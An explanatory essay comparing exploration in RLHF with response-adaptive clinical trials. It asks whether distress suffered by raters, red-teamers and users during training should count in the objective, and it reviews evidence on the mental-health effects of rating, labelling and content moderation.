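# Should harm to raters and users during exploration count in alignment training?

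## Feedback training and adaptive trials: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, after those models have learned to produce text from a large body of writing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for that stage of training. The judgments come from raters, whom a developer pays or recruits for the purpose. They can also come from users, whose reactions the developer collects after the model's release. In both cases, people have to read the outputs before anyone knows how good they are.

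For example, a model might be asked for a short account of a court case about cruelty to a child, and produce two. One gives the charges, the verdict and the sentence. The other describes the injuries in detail that nobody asked for. A rater reads both to the end to compare them, and picks the plain one. That choice goes into the training data and makes graphic accounts a little less likely, which is good for everyone who later asks the model about such a case. But the rater has had to read the graphic account, and may have forty more pairs to compare that afternoon.

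Casper and colleagues mention the emotional demands of evaluating outputs as a reason why raters make mistakes, so their concern is the data. They leave open whether the rater's distress matters for its own sake. If it does, the objective of training should include the harm people suffer during training as well as the quality of the final model. Designers of clinical trials have argued over much the same choice since 1933, because patients in a trial also receive treatments of unknown quality so that others can have something better.

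### How feedback training works

Casper and colleagues report that the commonest kind of feedback is a choice between two outputs. One round of training with such choices runs like this:

1. The developer draws a prompt, such as the request about the court case.
2. The model produces two responses. Its policy, meaning the rule by which it produces outputs at that point in training, gives every possible response some probability, so one prompt can yield quite different texts.
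3. A person reads both and picks the better one.
4. The developer fits a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score, so that the scores predict the choices people made.
5. The developer adjusts the policy so that responses with high scores become more likely.

Developers then repeat the round with the new policy, or run all the steps at once. The fourth step usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how scores turn into choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to a rival $y'$ is

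$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. In the fifth step, the developer looks for the policy that maximizes the average score minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting policy.

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only near the kinds of response that people have already judged. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that the starting model produced the responses in the data, so the data contain little information about responses that this model rarely gives. They add that the training carries a guarantee only if the judged responses adequately cover what the best policy would produce. Suppose a model answers every question about violence with a curt refusal. Raters never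 compare a refusal with a careful answer, so the reward model's score for a careful answer is a guess. To find out how good careful answers are, someone has to read attempts at them, and some of the attempts will be bad.

Exploration means trying outputs or policies of uncertain quality in order to learn about them. Some of it happens by chance, since the model samples its responses at random. Developers can also seek out the outputs that would teach them the most, and they now have a strong practical reason to do so. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained Gemma language models with a method that tracks the reward model's uncertainty and chooses informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 human choices, the method matched conventional training on 200,000. They credit the gain to several features, including exploration. Needing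 fewer choices also means that people have fewer outputs to read, though those outputs are not necessarily milder.

### How an adaptive trial works

A conventional clinical trial fixes the odds of receiving each treatment in advance, usually making them equal. In a trial of two treatments, about half the patients therefore get the worse one, and this continues even as evidence against it builds up, unless the trial stops early. The usual defence is that experts do not know at the outset which treatment is worse, a state ethicists call equipoise.

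Response-adaptive randomization changes the odds of receiving each treatment as results come in. When a patient arrives, the trial's statisticians use all the earlier results to set the odds for each treatment, then assign one at random using those odds. They use the patient's outcome to update the odds for the next patient. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, trace the idea to a 1933 proposal by Thompson, apparently the first adaptive trial design. Thompson's stated motive was the "saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

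The rule, now known as Thompson sampling, is to give each treatment with the current probability that it is the best one. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, set out the calculation for two treatments, A and B, starting from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With $r$ for successes, $s$ for failures and $n$ for patients on each treatment, the probability that B is better is

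$$P(p_B > p_A) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{r_B}\binom{r_A+r_B-k}{r_A}\binom{s_A+s_B+1+k}{s_A}}{\binom{n_A+n_B+2}{n_A+1}}.$$

Say two patients have had A and one of them recovered, while two have had B and both recovered. The sum comes to 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 and the denominator to 20, so B is better with probability 0.8. The fifth patient therefore has an 80% chance of getting B and a 20% chance of getting A. If that patient gets B and does not recover, the sixth patient's chance of getting B falls to 22/35, or about 63%. The 20% chance means the fifth patient may get the treatment that looks worse, but it lets doctors learn more about that treatment. Without it, a treatment that had bad luck with its first patients might never be tried again.

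Sokolova and colleagues simulated the rule with one treatment that works for 45% of patients and one that works for 30%. As evidence accumulated, the share of patients on the better treatment gradually rose above the half expected under equal odds. They also describe a later variant that raises each treatment's probability of being best to a chosen power, then rescales the results to add up to one. A power of zero gives equal odds, and a very large power sends everyone to the current leader. In the example above, where B's probability of being best was 0.8, the fifth patient would get B with probability two thirds under a power of one half, and 0.94 under a power of two.

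Trial designers have made little use of these ideas. Robertson and colleagues found that response-adaptive randomization was still rare and disputed in medicine, while Thompson sampling had become enormously popular in machine learning. Technology companies adopted it in the 2000s for tasks such as directing web traffic, where the stake is advertising revenue. Thompson had proposed the rule to spare patients. Liu and colleagues have since used it in a method for training language models, with the aim of needing fewer human judgments.

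### Arms and two kinds of regret

Mathematicians study both activities as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who can find out which machine pays best only by playing. Each option, whether a slot machine, a treatment or a candidate policy, is called an arm.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the standard form. There are $K$ arms, and arm $i$ has an average result $\mu_i$ that nobody knows at the start. In each round $t$ the experimenter chooses an arm $I_t$ and sees one result. After $n$ rounds the experimenter recommends an arm $J_n$ for use from then on. Writing $\mu^*$ for the average of the best arm, two quantities measure how well this went:

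$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right), \qquad r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}.$$

The cumulative regret $R_n$ is the total shortfall, over everyone in the test, from not having had the best arm. The simple regret $r_n$ is the shortfall of the arm recommended at the end, and does not include shortfalls during the test.

A trial with four patients illustrates the difference between cumulative and simple regret. Suppose the better treatment works for 45% of patients and the worse one for 30%. Each patient who gets the worse treatment then adds 0.15 to the cumulative regret, even if that patient recovers. If two patients get each treatment, the cumulative regret is 0.30, which means that 0.3 recoveries are lost on average. If the doctors then recommend the better treatment, the simple regret is zero.

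Now suppose three patients get the better treatment and one gets the worse. The cumulative regret falls to 0.15. But there is about a 5% chance that the three fail to recover while the one on the worse treatment does, and doctors going by those results would recommend the wrong treatment. The simple regret would then be 0.15, and every later patient who followed the advice would bear it. Such a result would be bad luck, but designs that are best for one kind of regret are in general not best for the other.

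### From patients to raters and users

Engineers already widely use the parallel between trials and training. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a field that increasingly treats alignment, the work of making a model behave as people want, as a bandit problem. The parts match up as follows.

| In a trial | In feedback training |
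|---|---|
| Treatment | Output, or the policy that produces it |
| Patient | Rater, or user whose reactions feed the training |
| Patient's outcome | Person's choice between outputs |
| Harm from a worse treatment | In-training harm |
| Treatment recommended at the end | Policy released at the end |
| Future patients | Later users |

The match is loosest in the middle of the table. When a treatment fails, the patient's bad outcome is both the harm and the data point, so a trial that counts outcomes also counts the harm. A rater's choice records which output was better, but not what it was like to read. Liu and colleagues define the regret of one comparison as the score of the best possible response minus the average score of the two responses shown. If someone asks for an accurate history of a massacre, the best response may well be distressing. A rater who reads two responses that both match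 the best score adds no regret but may still be distressed. Cumulative regret is therefore only a rough proxy for harm during training, and a more accurate count would require measuring the harm directly.

Raters also differ from patients in that they are there to do a job and have no use for the answer, whereas a patient needs treatment and hopes to get the better one. Users are closer to patients, since they asked the question and may act on the reply. The formal status of raters is also unsettled. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) examines when people who do such work count as research subjects and when they count as an extension of the research team.

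The question has two answers. One is that harm during training counts, and a developer should either weigh it against the benefits of learning or keep it under a limit. The other is that only the quality of the final policy counts, so a developer should judge training by the model it produces.

Bubeck and colleagues match each measure to a different kind of case. In a trial for a severe disease, they write, patients are treated during the test itself and a wrong choice has serious consequences, so the experimenter should keep cumulative regret low. A company comparing formulas for a skin cream finishes testing before it sells anything, so they call the cumulative regret of the test phase irrelevant. Liu and colleagues divide language models in a similar way. When a model learns from its users, the quality of every response matters. When it learns from paid annotators, the quality of the responses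 "is not important" as long as the model learns efficiently from the comparisons. By that division, the graphic account of the court case counts against the training only if a user receives it, not a rater. Both groups are choosing what an algorithm should optimize, and neither presents that choice as a judgment about what anyone owes to raters.

### How the question reached AI research

Two 2016 papers raised the issue for AI from different angles. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "safe exploration" among the field's practical problems. They wrote that a learning system sometimes has to take actions that don't look best on current information, and that these are dangerous because the system doesn't understand their consequences well. The damage is limited in a video game, but a robot helicopter can crash. Common exploration methods choose actions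 at random or assume untried actions will turn out well, so they do nothing to avoid such accidents. A little prior knowledge would often be enough to avoid them, just as someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

One remedy they considered was to have a human check risky actions beforehand, and their main concern was that there would be too many actions to check, or too little time. The human in that scheme is a safeguard, but in RLHF on a language model the check is often itself the risky action, because any harm the output does is to the person who reads it.

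In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) considered how autonomous experimentation, in which software itself runs experiments on its users, affects those users. They noted that experiments on users were not new, and that those on platforms such as Facebook had already caused controversy, but that the particular risks of autonomous experimentation had received too little attention even as companies tried it on a massive scale. In a talk that November, they drew on the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics. They read respect for persons as protecting users' autonomy, beneficence as minimizing the risk to users, and justice as distributing that risk fairly.

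Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, later connected the two lines of work. They define safe exploration as minimizing the harm from an algorithm's learning process, and cite Bird and colleagues for the point that justifying such risks is itself an ethical dilemma. Raji and Dobbe's main example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, while the company was gathering driving data to develop its system. She was not a paid participant in the test or a customer of the product.

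## How exploration chooses the outputs people see

Before a rater can compare two responses, the developer needs a rule for choosing which two to show. The rule determines which outputs people read during training and how many, so it largely determines how much harm reaches them. Researchers have designed such rules mainly to reduce the number of labels needed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, treats choosing comparisons as an experimental design problem with a limited annotation budget.

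### Passive sampling

The simplest rule draws both responses at random from the current model, and draws again if they are identical. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) called this passive exploration and described it as standard practice at the time. The rule doesn't score the responses, so it has no objective that could include harm. Raters therefore see harmful responses about as often as the model produces them.

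A good response may never come up during training if the model rarely gives it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a case with only two possible responses and a starting model that seldom gives the better one. The proof assumes training by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model from people's choices without a separate reward model. A parameter $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. For up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons, there is a fixed chance that every model produced during training stays well short of the best one. With $\beta$ at 0.01, that is more than 130,000 comparisons.

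### Double Thompson sampling

Active methods generate more candidate responses than they need and choose two to show people. Many use an ensemble, a set of small scoring networks trained on the same human choices but started from different random weights. The networks' scores tend to be close for responses similar to ones people have already judged, and further apart for others. The methods use this spread as a measure of uncertainty.

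Double Thompson sampling applies Thompson's 1933 rule twice. It draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes the response that this member scores highest. Then it keeps drawing members until one scores a different response highest, and takes that as the second response. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best.

Suppose the model can give only three responses to the request for an account of the court case: a plain account 80% of the time, a refusal 15% of the time and a graphic account 5% of the time. Under passive sampling, the graphic account appears in about 26% of pairs. Now suppose that, in an ensemble of ten, six members score the plain account highest, three the graphic account and one the refusal. Double Thompson sampling would then put the graphic account in about 78% of pairs. It would stop appearing once raters had rejected it often enough for all ten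 members to rank it lower.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested double Thompson sampling in 2024 with Gemini Nano, a small Google model, which produced 100 candidates for each prompt. A larger model simulated the raters. Double Thompson sampling needed roughly 3,000 comparisons to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. It also beat a rule that favoured high-scoring responses without measuring uncertainty.

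This method accounts for harm only through the score. The simulated rater was trained on people's judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it probably gave some harmful answers lower scores. The objective has no separate term for any harm from reading a response.

The theory has the same gap. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) defines regret so that the shortfalls of both responses count. For a related method, it proves that the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of comparisons, apart from factors that depend on the problem. Under that bound, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the average shortfall. Raters would thus see better responses as training went on, at least as measured by the reward.

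### Exploration bonuses

Another way to find rare responses is to reward the policy for moving towards them. These methods are optimistic, meaning that they treat a response of uncertain quality as about as good as it could plausibly be. This finds a good response when the estimate is right, but when it is wrong, a rater has to read a bad response before the comparison can correct the estimate.

Xie and colleagues' method, exploratory preference optimization, adds such a bonus to DPO. Each round takes one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde y_i$, from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A rater picks the better of the two, $y_i^+$, over the other, $y_i^-$. The next policy $\pi$ is the one that minimizes

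$$\alpha\sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i)\;-\;\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The second sum is ordinary DPO, which raises the probability of responses that people chose. The first sum gets smaller as the policy gives less probability to the starting model's responses, so it pushes the policy towards unfamiliar ones. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

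Under this method, half of the responses raters read come from the starting model, however much the current policy has improved. If the starting model is more harmful than the current policy, raters keep reading its harmful outputs until the run ends. The method then returns whichever policy from the run did best, and poor responses along the way do not count against it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tie the bonus more closely to the data. They turn each pair of responses into a list of numbers $\psi$ that describes how the two differ, and record past comparisons in a matrix $V$. The bonus is proportional to

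$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},$$

which is large when past comparisons have seldom involved that kind of difference. In the simplest case, where $n$ past comparisons involved exactly this difference and the rest were unrelated to it, the expression comes to $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$ for a small constant $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, three comparisons cut the bonus to half its initial size and 99 cut it to a tenth.

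The bonus depends on how well the data cover a kind of response, not on why the coverage is thin. A model may rarely describe injuries in detail because earlier training taught it not to. Raters will then have compared few such descriptions, so these descriptions will get as large a bonus as a harmless style the model has never tried.

Optimistic exploration can also waste raters' effort. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one response worth 1 and two worth 0. An earlier optimistic method makes both worthless responses more likely because it is uncertain how each compares with the good one. Raters then mostly compare the worthless responses with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays half a point or more below the best for up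 to $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. If $r_{\max}$ is ten times $\beta$, that is about 11,000 comparisons.

Taking one response from the starting model, as Xie and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Li and Yan show that this approach can also fail if the starting model mostly gives poor responses, because the current policy then wins nearly every comparison and the results provide little information. Their method compares the current policy with the previous one. They judge the method by cumulative regret, which counts poor responses shown during training, but again only as low scores.

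### Information-directed exploration

Information-directed exploration picks the pair whose comparison is expected to give the reward model the most information. For every pair of candidates, each member of the ensemble predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first. The method selects the pair for which these predictions vary most. If half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If every member predicts 0.5, neither response is favored, but the variance is zero because the predictions are identical. The method does not favor responses with good scores or exclude those with bad ones.

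Dwaracherla and colleagues tried a rule of this type, called "infomax", in 2024. It did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggested that it uses comparisons to gather useless information, such as a more precise score for a response that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. If so, raters would read more bad responses that could no longer help improve the model.

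In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues made the approach work much better. They started from a version of Google's Gemma with nine billion parameters and some 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. Training went through the prompts in batches of 64, as follows:

1. The current model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 networks predicted the outcome of every possible comparison between them, 120 for each prompt.
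3. The method sent the pair with the highest variance for judgment and left the other fourteen responses unread.
4. The choices from the batch updated the reward model and its ensemble, and then the language model.

They compared this with three other methods. Offline training used only choices between responses from the starting model. Periodic training collected new choices from an updated model every 400 batches. Online training updated after every batch, like the full method, but picked two of the sixteen responses at random. The online methods also needed a small positive number added to each training signal, which the team calls an affirmative nudge. Without it, performance eventually collapsed.

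Asghari and colleagues measured success by how often the trained model's response beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration matched offline training with less than a tenth as many choices. The researchers then fitted curves to both methods' results and extended them. They projected that information-directed exploration with a million choices would match offline training with a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. The tenfold gain is much better supported, because the 1,000-fold projection extends the offline curve about 5,000 times beyond the data.

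This experiment used a reward model in place of human raters, so no human read the outputs. The reward model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on human feedback, which means people had read some outputs earlier. It scored both responses and chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. A simulated rater does not get upset, tire or skip a task. If informative pairs are also more distressing, real raters may make more mistakes on them, and the gain could be smaller.

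The examples in the paper are mild. One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." The second pair is harmless to read, and it shows that informative responses need not be extreme. But the objective doesn't account for harm, so if the most informative pair included a graphic account of an assault, the method would still select it.

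Asghari and colleagues suggested choosing the prompts as well as the responses. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) does this by having each member of an ensemble vote for the best of twenty responses to a prompt. If the votes are split, the prompt goes to the rater. If they largely agree, the ensemble supplies the label itself. The method also discards pairs on which people's choices seem likely to be close to random. In tests with two small models and simulated judgments, it did better than three other methods given the same number of labels. In real use, people would read fewer outputs, but they would be reading outputs from the prompts on which the ensemble disagreed.

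### Counting the harm

Whether such savings reduce harm depends on three quantities. Let $N$ be the number of exposures, meaning the times a person reads an output, $p$ the chance that an exposure is harmful, and $s$ the average severity of the harm when it is. The expected harm is

$$H = N \times p \times s.$$

Suppose passive training needs 200,000 comparisons of two outputs each, or 400,000 exposures, and 1% of the exposures are harmful, with an average severity of one unit. The expected harm is 4,000 units. An active method that needs a tenth of the comparisons has 40,000 exposures. If 3% of those are harmful, with the same average severity, the expected harm is 1,200 units. It would reach 4,000 units if 10% were harmful, or if 5% were harmful and the average severity doubled. A tenfold cut in comparisons therefore lowers total expected harm unless the remaining exposures are, on average,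 at least ten times as harmful. If more than 10% of outputs were harmful under passive sampling, the rate could not rise tenfold, so total harm could increase only if severity also rose.

A lower total of harmful outputs can still leave each rater worse off. At 100 outputs a day, a rater in this example reads one harmful output a day under passive sampling and three under the active method. If the developer keeps the same raters and gives them a tenth of the work, each reads fewer harmful outputs. If it keeps a tenth of the raters on full days, each reads three times as many as under passive sampling. The formula also counts every exposure equally, but the fiftieth may do more damage than the first to people who read such material all day.

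The reduction in exposures also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If it would have collected 200,000 choices and now stops at 20,000, exposures fall tenfold. But it may instead keep collecting choices to get a better model. The projected 1,000-fold gain assumes a million choices, five times the 200,000 in the offline run. No developer is likely to pay for the billion choices that million would replace, so the billion is a poor baseline for harm avoided.

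Sending only the disputed prompts to people, as Singhal and colleagues do, can increase the proportion of harmful outputs raters see without changing the total. Suppose 20 prompts in 1,000 lead to a harmful output and the method sends half of the prompts to raters. If all 20 are disputed, $N$ halves, $p$ doubles and the total harm stays the same. Raters are better off only if the ensemble labels some of the harmful outputs itself. Other methods limit $p$ directly. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, requires every policy run during training to meet harmlessness constraints.

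### Are informative outputs more harmful?

No published study seems to have measured whether uncertainty-seeking methods select harmful outputs more often than passive sampling does. There is reason to expect that they do, because harmful outputs are rare in a model that has already had some safety training. People have therefore compared few of them, and the ensemble's scores for them should vary widely. But once a type of output has clearly lost to decent answers a few times, the ensemble can predict that it will lose again, so another comparison is no longer informative.

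*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement, which is of answer quality. It had 30 language models of very different sizes answer the same prompts, and applied several rules for picking two answers to compare. A large language model acted as the rater and scored answers from 1 to 5. For each rule, the table gives the average score of all the answers picked, the average score of the losing answers, and the gain on four benchmarks after DPO training on the resulting data.

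| Rule | All answers picked | Losing answers | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.04 | 3.56 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain pair (infomax) | 3.41 | 3.16 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.72 | 4.58 | 0.023 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 3.36 | 1.97 | 0.127 |

Seeking uncertainty led to worse answers. Melikidze and colleagues explain that the large recent models were reliably good, so there was little uncertainty about their answers, while the small older models were erratic. Part of the drop in quality may therefore come from having both kinds of model in the pool. Asghari and colleagues drew all sixteen candidates from one model, so this cause was absent from their experiment.

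Double Thompson sampling had the opposite effect. It picked better answers than chance did and would have been the best rule for readers, but the answers were so alike in quality that the trained model learned little from them. The rule in the last row, which Melikidze and colleagues devised, pairs a response that might be the best with one that might be the worst. It gave by far the largest benchmark gain of the four rules in this experiment, but it also gave the judge the worst answers to read.

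An answer's distance from a perfect 5 can serve as a crude measure of harm. Random answers fall short by 0.96 on average, and answers picked by double reversed Thompson sampling by 1.64, about 1.7 times as much. But 10,000 comparisons chosen by that rule trained a better model than 60,000 random ones, so the total shortfall would drop by about 70% even though the average answer was worse.

However, quality scores are a poor guide to harm. The judge scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and an accurate but distressing answer could score well on all four. Most of the harm may also come from a few very bad outputs, which averages hide.

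*Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of methods for detecting abuse in software projects, recommends choosing informative examples to label, partly because this finds more of the minority class. Toxic messages are the minority class, so labellers would read a higher share of them than in a random sample. Those messages came from people rather than a model in training, but a developer who wants to teach a model the limits of acceptable content has much the same need for rare examples, so raters may also see more harmful outputs.

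A direct test would be fairly simple. A developer could run passive and active selection on the same prompts, count the harmful outputs raters see under each, and ask the raters how the work affected them. The 2022 study *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* already did a version of the last step, surveying raters after tasks that could expose them to harmful language.

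## What rating does to raters

People who work on AI training encounter harmful material in three ways. Labellers sort harmful text that other people wrote, so a program can learn to recognize it. Raters judge what the model produces. Red-teamers try to provoke the model into harmful outputs, for instance by asking it to play a bigot, so the developer can find its weaknesses before release. Rating and red-teaming are exploration, because people learn how the model behaves by reading its outputs. Labelling isn't exploration, because the model didn't produce the text.

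The best-known case of injury in AI work involves labellers, and the best clinical data come from content moderators, who review posts on online platforms. Neither group was exploring a model, so their experience is only indirect evidence of what rating does to raters.

### Judging a model's outputs

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) had raters judge how toxic a model's text was and asked whether this work hurt their well-being more than similar work without negative language. About 30% answered "much more" and 32% "a bit more", while 11% said it affected them less. The researchers asked after the first 100 judgments and then roughly every two and three quarter hours. They counted each rater's most negative answer, so the 62% who felt worse includes anyone who gave either of the first two answers even once.

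*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* used a similar question to survey people who probed a chatbot for rule-breaking and people who judged its replies, and got a much milder result. In one task, 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) reported a worse effect than from similar work without harmful language. In two pilots of the probing task, a form of red-teaming, none of the 120 raters reported this, and most thought they had seen no harmful language.

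Much of this tenfold gap probably comes from the tasks and the scoring. Judging toxicity requires reading toxic text, while most raters of a chatbot that only occasionally breaks its rules see little that would upset them. If so, the harm depends heavily on which outputs the developer sends to people. Both surveys asked people to compare tasks rather than report symptoms, so they don't measure rates of anxiety, depression or lost sleep.

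### Provoking the harm oneself

Red-teamers help to create the material that upsets them. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the work riskier than only viewing such material. A red-teamer may have to write as a white supremacist to see whether the model will cooperate, then record the result and start again. Pendse and colleagues expect some workers to suffer moral injury, meaning guilt or shame from doing or witnessing something that violates their own moral beliefs.

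Part of their case is an analogy with American veterans. Those who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after allowing for how much violence they had seen. But killing in war is very different from typing prompts, which hurts nobody. A closer comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was simulated. Participants who received only text from the learner also showed signs of stress, though less than those who could see and hear her.

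At the end of 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* still found little empirical research on how red-teaming affects the people who do it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, have since tested 20 South Koreans before and after a 45-minute session. All had attended universities outside Seoul, which carry a strong stigma in South Korea. Their task was to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to express that stigma, and they judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

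Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100. The average rise was 1.08 times the standard deviation of their individual changes, a large effect, and negative feelings rose almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that the future might not turn out well.

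Kim and colleagues had no comparison group doing an equally demanding task with harmless text. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating had larger rises in negative feelings, so part of the effect may come from hard work rather than from the content. The choice of participants could have biased the result upward, because people reading insults about their own group probably suffer more than the average red-teamer, or downward, because the researchers turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma. Nobody reported lasting distress during the week when free counselling was available. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many felt that the work gave them some power over the stereotype. A count of harm during training would have to include their distress even though most of them wanted to continue.

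Evidence on longer-lasting effects comes mainly from a mid-2023 survey of 67 moderators, labellers and red-teamers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey along with interviews with 22 people in such jobs. Some described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness outside work. Red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model misbehave. But the 67 survey respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Only nine respondents were red-teamers, too few to estimate how common these effects are in that job.

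In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic told participants what they might encounter and asked them to attempt only what they felt able to handle. According to Pendse and colleagues, those participants felt positive about the work.

### The Kenyan labellers

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, made the harm AI training can do to data labellers widely known. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm, for workers in Kenya to label. Some of the text described child sexual abuse, torture, murder and suicide in graphic detail. The labellers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour. One told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child, and called the experience "torture."

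OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees in Kenya had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which became part of ChatGPT. The accounts of injury came from four anonymous employees. These accounts are good evidence that text alone can disturb someone for days, but they do not show how many labellers it affected.

This harm came from labelling, so a count of what people suffer while a model explores would leave it out. But the labels trained a detector that stops toxic outputs before they reach users, and a developer could use the same detector to keep those outputs from raters. The harm to raters would then fall partly because labellers had already read the worst material. Under an objective that counted only harm during exploration, this would look like pure improvement.

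Conditions for labellers seem to have changed little since. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas (2025) reported for the news agency AFP that teaching a model to write autopsy reports requires people to sort thousands of crime-scene images. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan, described spending whole days looking at dead bodies without any mental-health support. Labellers have begun to organize, and WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* describes a Data Labelers Association that campaigns for such support and better pay. Germany's development agency GIZ (2026) studied data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and found that care for trauma was still extremely limited. It also found that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm, so published cases probably understate the total.

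### From moderators to raters

Content moderators are the only comparable workers whose distress researchers have repeatedly measured with clinical questionnaires. Doctors in Barcelona published a case of PTSD in a moderator, which shows that the work can lead to a diagnosable illness (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024, *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*). *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) is the best source for rates. It surveyed 160 moderators at an international entertainment company, about 80% of its moderating staff. An earlier survey by the same group recruited anonymous volunteers online, and distressed people may have been keener to answer it. The high response rate makes that less of a worry in the 2025 survey.

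Spence and DeMarco used the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week that give a distress score from 0 to 40. Of the moderators, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 34.6% in the earlier survey. About a third scored at least 13, a level associated with clinical depression. But in a study of British students that they cite, 17.2% were in the moderate-to-severe range. The content therefore can't account for all of the moderators' distress, and it would be a mistake to treat 24% as the share of moderators injured by the work.

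The amount of exposure is more informative. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly, while those who saw it weekly or monthly scored only about 0.2 points higher. If exposure caused the difference, most of the harm comes from going from occasional to daily exposure, and giving all the harmful outputs to a few raters would do more harm than spreading them across many. But the moderators answered the survey only once, and people who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing.

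It isn't obvious that any of this applies to raters, because moderators see photographs and video of real cruelty, while raters mostly read text and know that a program wrote it. But the jobs overlap more than this difference suggests. Hate speech was the most common harmful content in Spence and DeMarco's survey, where 77% of moderators had been exposed to it, compared with 34% for child sexual abuse material. Zhang, Amores and colleagues found that about 90% of both moderators and labellers worked with text, although moderators were more likely to also see images.

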